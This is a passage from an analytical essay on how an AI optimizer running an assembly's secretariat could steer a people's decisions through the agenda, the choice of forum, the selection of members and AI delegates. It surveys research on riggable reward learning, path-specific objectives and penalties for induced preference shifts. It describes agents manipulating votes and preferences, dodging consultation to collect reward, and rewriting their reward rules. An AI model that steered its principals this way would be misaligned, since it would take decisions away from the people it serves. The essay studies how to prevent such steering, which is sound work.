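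The paper's abstract overstates its questionnaire results when it says that participants thought the mechanism fair. Only 11 of the 20 participants (55%) thought even the open design fair. They had a much better opinion of it than of the other design, although it steered them more successfully. They seem to have objected to a chair's visible power but not noticed the power of whoever had assigned the seats and the options.

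The participants were students at the California Institute of Technology who sat at screens behind partitions and could not talk. The design depends on this isolation because the subcommittees must not coordinate. In the example with target B, one member of the subcommittee that chose G preferred A to B. If that member had foreseen the final vote and backed A, A would have won the subcommittee by three votes to two and then beaten B. But 94.5% of votes followed the voter's preference between the two options on the screen. The experimenters also rotated the rankings from round to round, which made it hard to learn from experience. Delegates who had met for years and could talk over dinner would be harder to steer. The experimenters knew the rankings exactly because they had assigned them, but an administrator in a real organisation would have to infer them from interviews and private conversations.

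The same problem could arise innocently in the school assembly. Suppose discussion has persuaded 16 of the youngest delegates to rank Bilingual second, so that it would beat either Keep or Switch in a two-way vote. The secretariat proposes a working group of 15 to recommend the best way of keeping the ancestral language in the schools, and gives eight of the seats to elders, who know the language best. The group recommends Keep over Bilingual. The assembly then chooses between Keep and Switch, and Switch wins by 60 votes to 30. The elders could prevent this by recommending Bilingual, their second choice, but only if they considered the assembly's later vote as well as the question given to the group.

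### Drawing members by lot

Organisers of citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study a public question and recommend a policy, choose members by *sortition*, or random selection, partly so that nobody can pick them for their views. Ideally, everyone in the population would have the same chance of a seat and would accept it. But Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023), in *Mini-Public Selection*, explain that organisers cannot compel people to take part, as courts can with jurors. Instead, they usually invite thousands of people at random and draw the panel from those who volunteer.

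Some groups volunteer much more readily than others. Suppose 18% of the public, but only 5% of the volunteers for a climate assembly, are not very concerned about climate change. A simple lottery among the volunteers would give these people about five of 100 seats. Organisers therefore set quotas, such as 16 to 20 members who hold this view, and a computer program draws a panel that meets every quota.

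Quotas correct the imbalances that someone thought to measure. If 40% of the invented people speak the ancestral language at home but only 20% of the volunteers do, perhaps because the invitation was in the majority language, a lottery for 90 seats would give these speakers about 18 seats, half the 36 that would match their share of the population. Quotas for age, sex and village might leave that gap almost unchanged. A secretariat that wanted Switch could set all three quotas accurately and omit one for home language.

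The program that draws the panel also leaves some discretion. The programs now in wide use try to make volunteers' chances of selection as equal as possible, but many different lotteries can give every volunteer the same chance. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, point out that details of the software then determine which lottery the organisers get. That lottery may use only a few of the possible panels, so that some people always serve together or never do.

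Their alternative gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. In principle, one could draw names at random, discard the panel if it breaks a quota, and repeat until one passes. That would take far too long, so they wrote a faster program with the same result, which worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. The method maximises the lottery's *entropy*, a measure of its unpredictability:

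> H = −Σ λ(P) log λ(P),

where λ(P) is the chance of drawing panel P. It leaves the organisers no discretion once they have set the quotas. When de Azevedo and Gölz removed one category of quotas, such as age, their program was also more likely than the usual ones to satisfy the missing quotas by luck. This gives some protection to groups that nobody thought to list, but it cannot make up for people who never volunteered.

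Volunteers can also lie about themselves. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example based on a real selection. A panel of ten reserves two seats for people who are less concerned about climate change and eight for people who are more concerned. Among 100 volunteers, only four are less concerned. If everyone answers honestly, each of the other 96 has about an 8% chance of selection (8/96). If one of them claims to be less concerned, that person is one of five competing for two seats and has a 40% chance. If the person is selected, the more concerned side also gains a seat reserved for less concerned people.

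No selection program can remove this temptation while keeping the panel representative, because filling the reserved seats requires giving volunteers from scarce groups a better chance. The common method *leximin* can make the temptation much worse. It raises the lowest chances of selection as far as it can without limiting the highest, and in the worst case a single liar can become certain of a seat. Methods that hold down the highest chances are safer, especially when the pool of volunteers is large, but they can leave some people with no chance of selection.

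Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, try to avoid both problems with a method that they call Goldilocks. It minimises

> max(π)/avg(π) + γ × avg(π)/min(π),

where π stands for the volunteers' chances of selection and γ sets how much weight to give to the lowest. On data from real assemblies it did nearly as well as the best specialised method at each end. They also describe a way to show that the draw is honest. The organisers publish a numbered list of panels, usually 1,000 of them, with the names hidden, and draw one number in public. Volunteers can work out their own chances by counting the panels that include them.

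A public draw would expose a secretariat that stacked the panel afterwards, but not one that had influenced the pool. The secretariat could influence the pool even with a true statement. If it announced that few speakers of the ancestral language had volunteered, it might encourage those speakers to come forward, but it would also tell supporters of Switch which box to tick. In a small community, neighbours would know who was lying about the language they spoke at home, but would find it harder to check a claim to be undecided about the schools.

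A panel's membership can also change after the draw. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2026) studies how to choose a panel that will stay representative if members drop out at the last minute. Whoever sets the dates has some influence over who drops out, since a meeting during the harvest will lose farmers.

*Statement from the Citizens Assembly* (2018) reports that Ireland's Citizens' Assembly needed 13 new members before a weekend meeting on how the country holds referendums. Recruiters were supposed to knock on doors in assigned areas, but one found seven members by telephone through friends and family. The assembly's staff discovered this in a random check of recruitment records after the meeting had voted. The assembly concluded that it could no longer determine the majority view on four questions, two of which had been decided by majorities of 52%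 and 51%. A few improperly recruited members were enough to make close votes unreliable, although the statement does not suggest that the recruiter wanted a particular result.

Organisers may also have to choose places before they can choose people. In countries such as Germany, municipalities hold residents' contact details, so an assembly can draw members from only a limited number of cities. In *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, Gölz, Maly and colleagues develop ways to select the cities at random while giving every resident the same chance of a seat. If the secretariat picked the cities, an honest lottery within each one would give much less protection against capture.

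### Sending an AI delegate

A secretariat could avoid choosing among members by offering each of them a seat filled by an AI agent. This would help people who cannot leave work or travel to the assembly. But the secretariat would also be choosing a new forum, one in which the agents do the deliberating.

The public platform *Habermolt* gives some early evidence of how this might work. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It regularly looks through the open deliberations, decides which ones it has enough information to join, and writes an opinion on the user's behalf. It also ranks the proposed group statements and can propose its own. The user need not know that any of this is happening. By May 2026, the platform had 159 agents, which had submitted 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations.

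Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. On a scale where 1 means two texts match completely, the average similarity within a deliberation was 0.745 for agents working alone and 0.649 after an interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. The comparison with interviews is rough because only 33 opinions were based on them, and people who make time for an interview may differ from those who do not. Two agents can also use similar words but rank the proposals differently.

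If the similarity does come from the agents, it matters for a close vote. Suppose members prefer Bilingual to Switch by 48 to 42. Agents that made unrelated mistakes would misreport some members in each direction, and many of these mistakes would cancel out. But if the agents shared a slight leaning towards Switch, misreporting just four Bilingual supporters as preferring Switch would reverse the result. Using agents from several suppliers might not help much, because the opinions of agents that users ran outside the platform, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike, at 0.747.

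Users can correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email shows them an action that another AI system has flagged as likely to misrepresent them. Even so, only 8 of the 91 users whose platform-hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. Correcting an agent's notes affects its later actions but does not change its earlier contributions. The platform also places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until each agent reconsiders, so it counts absent members as lukewarm about proposals their agents have not yet considered.

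An observer applying a self-determination criterion might well conclude that the members had governed the decision, since every member had a delegate and could overrule it. But *Habermolt* warns that agents which misrepresent their users could distort the outcome "while creating the appearance of broad participation". For the assembly, an interview on the school question before each vote would be a sensible minimum, though it would use up some of the time the agents were meant to save.

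### The Act of Free Choice

Governments chose who would speak for a people long before AI delegates were possible. In 1969, in what Indonesia called the Act of Free Choice, about 1,025 people decided on behalf of roughly 800,000 that western New Guinea would remain part of Indonesia.

West Papua had been a Dutch colony. In 1962, the Netherlands and Indonesia signed the New York Agreement on its future. No Papuans took part in the negotiations. Musgrave (2015), in *An analysis of the 1969 Act of Free Choice in West Papua*, sets out the terms. The United Nations would administer the territory briefly and then hand it to Indonesia. By the end of 1969, the inhabitants would decide whether to stay with Indonesia or cut their ties. All resident adults except foreign nationals were eligible to take part, and the process had to follow "international practice". But Indonesia would be responsible for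 the arrangements, and the United Nations would only advise and help.

Indonesia decided not to let each adult vote. It used *musyawarah*, an Indonesian practice of consultation that aims at consensus, with enlarged versions of the territory's eight regional councils. The UN representative, Fernando Ortiz Sanz, had suggested direct voting in the towns and collective consultation elsewhere, but Indonesia refused. Saltford, in *The United Nations, West Papua and the Act of Free Choice*, draws on UN, British and Australian archives to describe what followed. Committees that Indonesia had organised picked approved people from each region. In Biak, the journalist Hugh Lunn saw plain-clothes soldiers choose the representatives from a small crowd and arrest three people who were holding placards in favour of a direct vote. Several representatives later said that the authorities had kept them away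 from their families for weeks, threatened and bribed them, and made those who were due to speak rehearse their lines. The representatives then declared their choice in public, and the official result was unanimous. (Saltford gives the number of votes as 1,022.)

Indonesia coerced the representatives as well as selecting them, so the case cannot show what it could have achieved by selection alone. But selection made the coercion feasible, because officials can isolate, threaten and rehearse a thousand people, which would be very difficult with several hundred thousand voters in a secret ballot.

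Indonesia argued that the Papuans were not developed enough for a direct vote. There was some precedent for treating remote areas differently. Musgrave notes that about half the population lived outside the area the Dutch administered, and that the Dutch had appointed 12 of the 28 members of the territory's council in 1961 to represent places they thought unready for elections. But Saltford points out that Papuans had already voted directly under the Dutch and did so again in Indonesia's own elections in 1971. Under a UN resolution of 1960, a territory was also supposed to join another state only through a democratic process "based on universal adult suffrage", so if the Papuans had been unready to vote, that was a reason to delay the decision.

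Outside supervision did not help, because the supervisors also wanted the matter closed. According to Saltford, the United Nations and the Dutch had privately told Indonesia as early as 1963 that they would accept a process with as few as 800 representatives and no direct vote. The Secretary-General's report replaced "international practice" with "Indonesian practice", and the General Assembly took note of the result.

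A direct vote would have replaced the selected representatives, but someone would still have had to decide whose votes to count together. In 1961, the two halves of British Cameroon voted separately on whether to join Nigeria or Cameroon. By Saltford's figures, nearly 250,000 people voted in the north and 60% chose Nigeria, while 330,000 voted in the south and 70% chose Cameroon. Each half joined the country its majority chose. If officials had counted all the votes together, Cameroon would have won the whole territory with about 57%, and the north would have joined it against the wishes of most northern voters. Neither way of counting puts pressure on voters, and which one is right depends on whether the territory contained one people or two.

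### The Navajo council

The United States government used much less force when it chose a forum for the Navajo in 1923. Until then, the Navajo had no single council that could act for the whole people. When oil companies asked for leases in the early 1920s, officials put the requests to gatherings of Navajo in the part of the reservation where the companies wanted to drill. These gatherings approved one lease and turned down most of the others.

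In 1923, the Interior Department issued regulations for a tribal council of 12 delegates to represent the entire reservation. The council could not meet without a federal commissioner, Herbert Hagerman. At its first meeting, that July, it authorised Hagerman to sign oil and gas leases on the tribe's behalf.

This comes close to capture in the sense used for the school assembly. Navajo delegates cast the votes, but the government had moved the decision to a body it had designed and whose meetings it controlled, so nobody needed to change the opinions of the people who had refused the leases. The delegates did have some independence. Their chairman, Chee Dodge, was an established Navajo leader, and they hoped the government would help the tribe obtain more land. There was also a reasonable argument for a council of the whole people, because without one, those who lived near the oil would decide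 about a resource that belonged to everyone. An optimizer could easily find an equally good argument for whichever forum suited it.

The council that the government had created grew, gained powers of its own and became the legislature of the Navajo Nation. Navajo voters could still reject federal plans, as they did with the Indian Reorganization Act in 1935. A forum's origin is therefore poor evidence of whom it serves decades later, although leases signed in the meantime may still be in force.

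### The Niyamgiri village assemblies

In the Niyamgiri hills of eastern India, a government chose the forum for deliberating over a proposed mine but did not get the answer it wanted. The hills are sacred to the Dongria Kondh, one of the peoples who live there, and contain bauxite, an aluminium ore. A mining company owned by the state of Odisha planned to extract the bauxite for a refinery run by Vedanta. In April 2013, India's Supreme Court ruled that village assemblies must first consider whether the mine would violate the inhabitants' forest rights, including their right to worship.

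The state government picked 12 of the more than 100 villages in and around the hills to hold assemblies. Campaigners and the national Ministry of Tribal Affairs objected that other affected villages should also have a say. The 12 assemblies met in July and August 2013, and all of them rejected the mine. The national environment ministry refused permission in January 2014.

The state could have obtained consent by choosing the villages only if some villages were willing to consent. In the council arithmetic, the secretariat can win with nine supporters but not with none. Opposition to the mine was strong across the hills after years of campaigning, and people could see the refinery nearby, so they did not depend on the state to tell them what the project would involve. If the state picked the villages it thought most likely to agree, as critics suspected, their refusal is stronger evidence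 of general opposition than the refusal of 12 villages drawn by lot would have been.

The state also had little control over what happened once it had named the villages. A village assembly in India includes every adult on its electoral roll, so officials could not pick a few approved residents to speak for the rest, as officials in New Guinea had. The Supreme Court required a judge to attend each meeting and certify that neither the company nor either government had influenced it. Ortiz Sanz had watched soldiers choose representatives in Biak and declined to intervene. The judges at Niyamgiri answered to a court with no stake in the mine, and journalists and campaigners were also watching.

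These protections applied to a single round of meetings. In 2016, the state's mining company asked the Supreme Court to let the assemblies vote again, and the court declined. The refusal mattered because anyone who can reconvene a forum at will needs to win only once. If each new round had a one in ten chance of producing consent, consent would be more likely than not within seven rounds.

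## Requiring that the outcome not depend on the optimizer

The judges at Niyamgiri had to certify that each village meeting was free of company and government influence. A designer could hold the optimizer to a similar standard by adding an *independence condition* to the self-determination criterion. Such a condition limits outside influence on the members' process. The strictest version would count a decision as the members' own only if nothing the optimizer did could have changed it. This would cover steering through the agenda, information and the forum, as well as by methods nobody has thought of yet.

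### Asking the elders or the assembly

The most exact version of this condition comes from research on AI systems that learn their goals while acting on them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. A banker gets rewards more easily, so a child who wants rewards has a reason to ask whichever parent will say "banker".

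The school decision can have the same structure. Suppose the optimizer must find out whether the people want Keep or Switch and then support that policy. It may consult either the elders or the assembly, and the first answer settles the matter. It earns 10 if the answer is Switch and 1 if the answer is Keep. Its power over the result depends on how the two answers are related:

| What the optimizer believes | Expected earnings if it asks the elders | If it asks the assembly | How often its choice decides the result |
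|---|---|---|---|
| The two always agree, and Keep and Switch are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Never |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Half the time |
| The elders will say Keep and the assembly Switch | 1 | 10 | Always |

In the last row the process is *riggable*, meaning the optimizer can shift the expected result by its choice of actions. In the first row it is *uninfluenceable*, because a fact outside the optimizer's control fixes the result and the optimizer can only discover it. In the middle row the process is unriggable, but the optimizer can still influence it.

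To put this in symbols, let *x* be a policy, *w* a way the world might be (here, a pair of answers), *h* a complete record of what the optimizer did and observed, and π its plan of action. Adapted to the schools, the process is unriggable if, at every stage,

> Σₕ P(h | π) P(x | h) is the same for every plan π.

No plan then makes any policy more likely on average. The process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule, P(x | w), says how the state of the world determines the policy, and

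> P(x | h) = Σ_w P(x | w) P(w | h).

The optimizer's actions then affect only how much it learns about *w*. As in the exam trial, no way of gathering evidence can shift a rational belief about *w* on average, so every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

The middle row shows why the reverse does not hold. When the elders would say Switch and the assembly would say Keep, the result is certain to be Switch if the optimizer asks the elders and Keep if it asks the assembly. A fixed rule can assign only one result to that case, so it cannot match both.

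A riggable process can also make an optimizer behave wastefully. Suppose convening the assembly reduces the optimizer's reward by 1 and asking the elders doesn't reduce it. An optimizer that already knows both answers will still convene the assembly, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, even though it learns nothing from the meeting and gets less reward for supporting either policy.

The optimizer may also avoid asking at all. In one of their simulations, Armstrong and colleagues had both parents favour the medical career, and gave the two careers even odds if the agent asked neither parent. The trained agent avoided both parents and went straight for the banker's money. This scored 4.9 by the agent's own measure, but −0.1 by the standard either parent would have given it. An optimizer that expected everyone to say Keep might likewise keep finding reasons to delay the consultation while it supplied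 majority-language textbooks.

### Even odds can hide a reversal

Unriggability is too weak a condition for the schools. If Keep and Switch are equally likely to win, the optimizer can swap the labels on the ballot papers so that each vote counts for the other policy. Each policy still has a 50% chance, so the process still counts as unriggable, but the members always get the policy they voted against.

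With fixed earnings of 10 and 1, the optimizer would gain nothing from this. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that would gain. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays and which side must win for the agent to earn its reward. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule for which side must win, but not the rule for which side it plays. It does so because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

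The optimizer could have a similar motive. Suppose there is an even chance that the ministry will subsidise majority-language textbooks. The delegates would resent the pressure, so they would vote for Keep with the subsidy and for Switch without it. Supporting Switch is worth 10 to the optimizer with the subsidy and 4 without it, and supporting Keep is always worth 1. With honest labels, the optimizer gets 1 with the subsidy and 4 without it, an average of 2.5. With swapped labels, it gets 10 with the subsidy and 1 without it, an average of 5.5.

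Unriggability does prevent the optimizer from swapping the labels after it learns anything about how the vote will go, because the condition applies at every stage. If a poll had already put the chance of Keep at 70%, swapping the labels would raise the chance of Switch from 30% to 70%, and the process would count as riggable.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that any unriggable process gives the same results on average as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of possible worlds. For the middle row of the table, that matching process would assign weights of 1.5 to Switch and −0.5 to Keep when both bodies say Switch, and 0.5 to each when they disagree. These weights produce the right averages, but a school cannot carry out a language policy with a negative weight. A people therefore needs the stronger condition, uninfluenceability, under which the optimizer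 cannot change the result in any particular case.

### The vote that would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by tying it to a hypothetical. An agent that must pursue whatever goal someone writes in an envelope within the next hour can write the goal itself. If it must pursue the goal that someone *would* have written had nobody switched it on, writing its own note is pointless, because the note says nothing about what would otherwise have been there. In symbols, the fixed rule becomes

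> P(x | w) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, w) P(x | h),

where π₀ is a default plan that the designer has chosen in advance.

Under this requirement, the optimizer in the schools example would have to support whichever policy the members would have chosen without it. It could still draft a ballot offering only Switch and Keep, but that would not change which policy it had to support.

The default plan determines whose answer counts as the right one. In the simulations, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer counted. When all four combinations of answers were equally likely, an ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected to earn 5.2 but earned only 2.45 when judged by the mother's answers. The counterfactual agent walked further and earned 5.0. If the assembly were in the mother's place, the designer's choice of default would also be a choice of forum, because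 it would make the elders' opinion irrelevant before anyone asked for it.

A worse problem is that the actual vote loses its authority. Suppose the delegates would have chosen Keep without the optimizer. Instead they read the optimizer's honest account of a bilingual school that has done well elsewhere, argue about it for a year and choose Bilingual. A counterfactual optimizer would still have to support Keep, a decision nobody made, over the delegates' actual decision.

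### Removing the reason to steer

One way around this is to let the real vote decide what the schools do and use the hypothetical vote only to score the optimizer. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed a method of this kind in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of an agent's environment *delicate* if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to do harm by manipulating it. A person's political beliefs are one of their examples.

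An agent can have a reason to control something only if a causal path runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to its reward. For the optimizer, one such path runs from the ballot it drafts, through the vote, to the cost of supporting the winner. A *path-specific objective* cuts this path by scoring each possible action as though the delicate part of the world developed as it would under some default action.

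Suppose the assembly would choose Bilingual from an open ballot, but Switch from a ballot that offers only Switch and Keep. Supporting each policy costs the same as before, but the narrow ballot costs slightly more to prepare because the secretariat has to justify leaving out an option.

| Cost in the first year, in millions | Open ballot | Switch or Keep only |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the ballot | 0.3 | 0.5 |
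| Supporting the policy that wins | 12 | 2 |
| Total under an ordinary objective | 12.3 | 2.5 |
| Total with the vote held at Bilingual | 12.3 | 12.5 |

The ordinary optimizer prefers the narrow ballot by a wide margin, and the path-specific one prefers the open ballot.

The path-specific optimizer can still respond to what really happens. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10, while the path-specific agent takes the long way round and earns 1. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the path-specific agent uses the short path. Similarly, the optimizer would support Switch at once if the delegates chose it for their own reasons, so their vote keeps its authority.

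However, the method removes only the incentive to steer the vote, and an agent can still change the result without that incentive. Suppose the narrow ballot costs 0.1 million to prepare because it is shorter. The totals in the last row become 12.3 and 12.1, so the path-specific optimizer chooses the narrow ballot to save on preparation, and Switch wins.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also *stable*, meaning that actions with some other purpose are unlikely to harm it. They compare a suitable system to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives any amount of fumbling. The assembly of three camps lacks this stability, because each of the three possible two-option ballots produces a different winner.

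Their own experiment shows that tastes can drift without stability. It simulated a recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed the drift without much loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and tastes drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. This kind of drift may be the likelier danger for a language with few speakers, since children can get used to majority-language tools even if the optimizer has no incentive to influence the vote.

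It would also be hard to check that an optimizer was using the right hypothetical vote. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't measure path-specific effects over more than a single step without further assumptions, although simulations can. The designer would need a model of how the delegates would have voted, and whoever built that model could bias the scores.

A more recent proposal, *MONA* (2025), applies the same test for incentives to an agent that looks only one step ahead and relies on an overseer's approval to guide it towards longer-term goals. The agent provably has an incentive to control only the immediate result and the approval it receives, whereas an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has an incentive to control everything that follows from its actions. A secretariat trained with MONA would have no reason to plant an idea in spring to influence a vote in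 autumn. It would still have a reason to influence whoever approved its work, so the protection would be much weaker if the delegates themselves did the approving.

### Penalising changes in what people want

An optimizer may change members' preferences as well as their votes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that designers predict preference changes before they deploy a system and penalise any that differ much from changes they already trust. Their two reference points were the preferences users started with and the "natural" preferences users would develop if they were shown items at random. They scored the recommender by adding up how engaging its choices were under users' actual, initial and natural preferences.

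| Engagement under | Recommender without penalty | Recommender with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Users' actual preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| All three together | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender drove users towards a narrow range of tastes that made their choices easier to predict. The penalised version did better on the total, as expected, since the researchers trained it to maximise that total. The more useful result is that the penalty reduced engagement by about 30%. All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded.

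In the assembly, a random recommender would be a secretariat that drew motions by lot. If it drew one of the three two-option ballots each time, each policy would win a third of the time. Ten Switch results in a row would stand out from this baseline, but a single one would not, and a people may decide the language of its schools only once in a generation.

This approach also leaves open whose preferences the optimizer should serve once it can change them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight answers and found a flaw in each. Their model covers a single person, but they think it could easily be extended to the changing values of a group.

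| Preferences that count | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| Those people hold at each moment | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| Those they hold at the end | The system has even more freedom to change them |
| Those they held at the start | People cannot change their minds |
| Those they would have developed without the system | The system cannot help them improve on that course, and may still influence them badly |
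| Those they hold at each moment, provided that these develop as they would have without the system | The system may be too cautious to be useful |
| Those they hold now, looking one step ahead | Some influence pays off at once, as clickbait does |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All those they might come to hold, none of which may rate the system worse than inaction | Inaction may be the only choice left |

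The first answer is particularly risky for cultures because they last so long. In one of the examples, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first step at −100, but once converted he rates each further step at +100, so converting him raises the total rating if the system will deal with him for more than two steps. If each step were a generation, the people who lost the ancestral language might rate Switch at −100, and every generation raised in the majority language might rate it at +100. An optimizer that added up their ratings would favour Switch if it counted at least three generations. Carroll and colleagues also prove, for a simple class of cases, that whenever the changed person would give higher ratings in the long run, a system that optimizes over a long enough period will have an incentive to make the change.

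The last answer in the table is their own proposal. If θ stands for any set of preferences that people might come to hold, a plan π is acceptable only if

> EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the value that people with those preferences would expect from it. This would rule out harmful steering, but it would also rule out most help. The optimizer could perhaps print better textbooks for the policy already in force. Almost anything that helped to move the people between Keep, Bilingual and Switch would be unacceptable to some set of preferences that members might hold, even if every living member had asked for it.

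Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this robustness reduces alignment to triviality. They regard influence on people's preferences as natural and unavoidable, and would limit it instead of trying to eliminate it. One of their limits concerns conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. If *D* measures that conflict at each time *t*, an acceptable system must keep

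> Σₜ γᵗ Dₜ ≤ ε,

where γ discounts later conflict and ε is the most that the system may cause. An assistant that made majority-language lessons irresistible to children who also wanted to be speakers of their grandparents' language would use up this allowance quickly. But a limit on conflict could also encourage a system to weaken the children's attachment to the old language, which would remove the conflict just as well. Kanwal and Tran would restrict such changes with further limits, and present the whole scheme as a starting point for others to refine.

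Their model also separates what an AI system does from the *interaction structure*, which covers how people receive information and options and how the system asks for their views. Designers and institutions set this structure. In the assembly, people would write the rules for motions and briefings, and the optimizer would work within them. It would be important for those people to be the members, not the optimizer's suppliers.

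### Influence compared with what?

All these proposals need a *baseline*, the course of events against which to measure an agent's influence. Researchers working to prevent unwanted side effects from AI systems have tested several baselines, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes the three most common.

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. For the schools, that would be whichever language they used when the optimizer started. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) points out that this baseline counts all natural change as a side effect. If the delegates adopted Switch without any help, the optimizer would count the change as a side effect and have a reason to resist it. That would bring back the fixed list of traits that a self-determination criterion was meant to replace.

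Freezing a record of the members' values would not solve the problem. According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), any fixed statement of values will fit badly in situations that the AI system creates, because the concepts people used to express those values change meaning. For example, elders might tell the optimizer that children should "learn in our language", and every pupil might later get a device that can translate any lesson instantly. Asking the elders again in the same words would not show whether a translated lesson counted.

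A second baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. This baseline allows for natural change, but it can give the agent a reason to undo its good work. Suppose the optimizer helped the people publish a dictionary, and their fading language began to recover. Without the optimizer, the language would have kept fading. An optimizer penalised for that difference would have a reason to withdraw the dictionary. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that under this baseline an agent should reverse its past effects as far as it can, regardless of the harm this may do.

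The third baseline restarts the comparison at every step, using what would happen if the agent did nothing *now*. This would protect the dictionary, but it would also protect the results of any earlier steering. If a slanted briefing won over 16 delegates last year, their new opinions are part of this year's baseline, and correcting them would count as new influence. As *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) explains, an agent should undo some of its effects and not others, and a stepwise baseline does not distinguish between them.

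Doing nothing can also steer a group. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) makes the general point that baselines built on inaction do not always represent safe behaviour. If the ministry were still threatening to close the schools, and the delegates had come to rely on the secretariat to draft their motions, the secretariat's silence would lead to the schools closing. Its silence would be neutral only if the delegates still drafted motions themselves.

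*SafeLife 1.0* warns that "every baseline has its disadvantage". For worlds in which small differences grow quickly, it runs the simulation many times without the agent and compares the whole range of results. Nobody can rerun a culture, so a designer would have to predict what would have happened without the optimizer. The designer might predict fairly well how delegates would have voted without a particular briefing, but after 30 years of schooling with the optimizer's help, there would be no good way to say what the culture would have been without it.

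### Cultures have always changed through outsiders

A strict independence condition also seems to rest on a misunderstanding of how cultures develop. Patten observes that people form their beliefs and practices in exchange with members of other groups, and that the results are often hybrid. Cultural Survival, an organisation that supports Indigenous peoples, similarly says in an article on tourism that all societies take in outside elements and continually reinvent themselves. Yu and Shepard said much the same of the Machiguenga.

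The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised this objection to Kymlicka in the 1990s, arguing that people can make a life out of materials from many cultures and need not belong to any single one. If Waldron is right, no culture has a version that outsiders haven't affected, and under a criterion that required one, every culture would count as lost.

Kymlicka replied that cultural materials become available to people only once they are part of a shared vocabulary of social life. Patten doubts that this proves the existence of separate cultures, since people with very little in common can still improvise a meaningful conversation. But Kymlicka's reply does suggest the more modest claim that a foreign song, school subject or religious practice can come to belong to a culture because members took it up, argued over it and taught it to their children. Self-determination depends on how they came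 to adopt it, which a baseline without any outsiders would not measure.

An independence condition could also restrict only the optimizer, leaving neighbours, traders and missionaries free to influence the people as before. There is good reason to treat the optimizer differently, because it alone is scored on whether the members govern their own changes. A trader who talked the Machiguenga into buying metal tools did not also have to certify that they had decided freely. History is not a very reassuring guide either, since some of those earlier outsiders used force, and a culture can survive conquest without having governed its own changes.

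The most workable version of the condition would therefore let the result depend on what the optimizer knew and how well it explained things, but not on which policy was easiest for it to support. An auditor could extend the test already suggested for briefings to everything the optimizer does, by running the optimizer in a simulated assembly once with Switch as the easiest policy to support and once with Keep. The auditor would not have to imagine the culture without the optimizer, because the optimizer is present in both runs.

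The test would miss any slant that did not depend on the earnings. For example, a system trained mostly on majority-language data might describe Switch more fluently in both runs. The test would also miss the cheap two-option ballot, which a path-specific optimizer would draft whichever policy it had to pay for. The members would therefore still need a process whose outcome does not depend on small accidents, such as one in which delegates can add options to any ballot and draw lots for seats.

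They would also have to decide which effects to restrict. In the recommendation experiment, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' tastes as delicate but allowed the system to influence their loyalty to the service, reasoning that a system may earn loyalty by doing its job well. They call the choice of what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision. For the schools, the votes are an obvious candidate, but so are children's reading habits, which will affect how the next generation votes. If the optimizer may not influence those habits on purpose, it can hardly be asked to encourage children to read in the ancestral language.

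Making the process fully uninfluenceable would also make it hard for a people to revise its own rules, which is one of the main things a self-governing people does. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so its designers have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance. A people would have to fix who may vote, on what, and what counts as a vote before anyone switched the optimizer on, and changing those rules later would open a new route for influence. Path-specific objectives are more flexible, because the optimizer has no reason to exploit a rule change as long as the designer has treated the rules as delicate. But it would still be able to exploit one, and would have a reason to as soon as somebody changed its objective.

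## Requiring that members hold power over their own procedures

A people that wants to keep revising its rules cannot shield its decisions from all influence, but it can insist on controlling how it makes them. The secretariat could then still argue for Switch, draft motions and run trials, as long as the members could overrule it on what to put on the ballot, what to investigate and who meets to decide. Political theorists developed conditions like these for citizens facing governments and peoples facing states, so applying them to an optimizer extends their work.

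### Dahl's criteria and the three routes

Robert Dahl's *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) sets out five criteria for a democratic process. Each restricts at least one way the secretariat could steer the assembly.

| Criterion | What it requires | Route it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the agenda | Members alone decide how matters come up for decision | Agenda |
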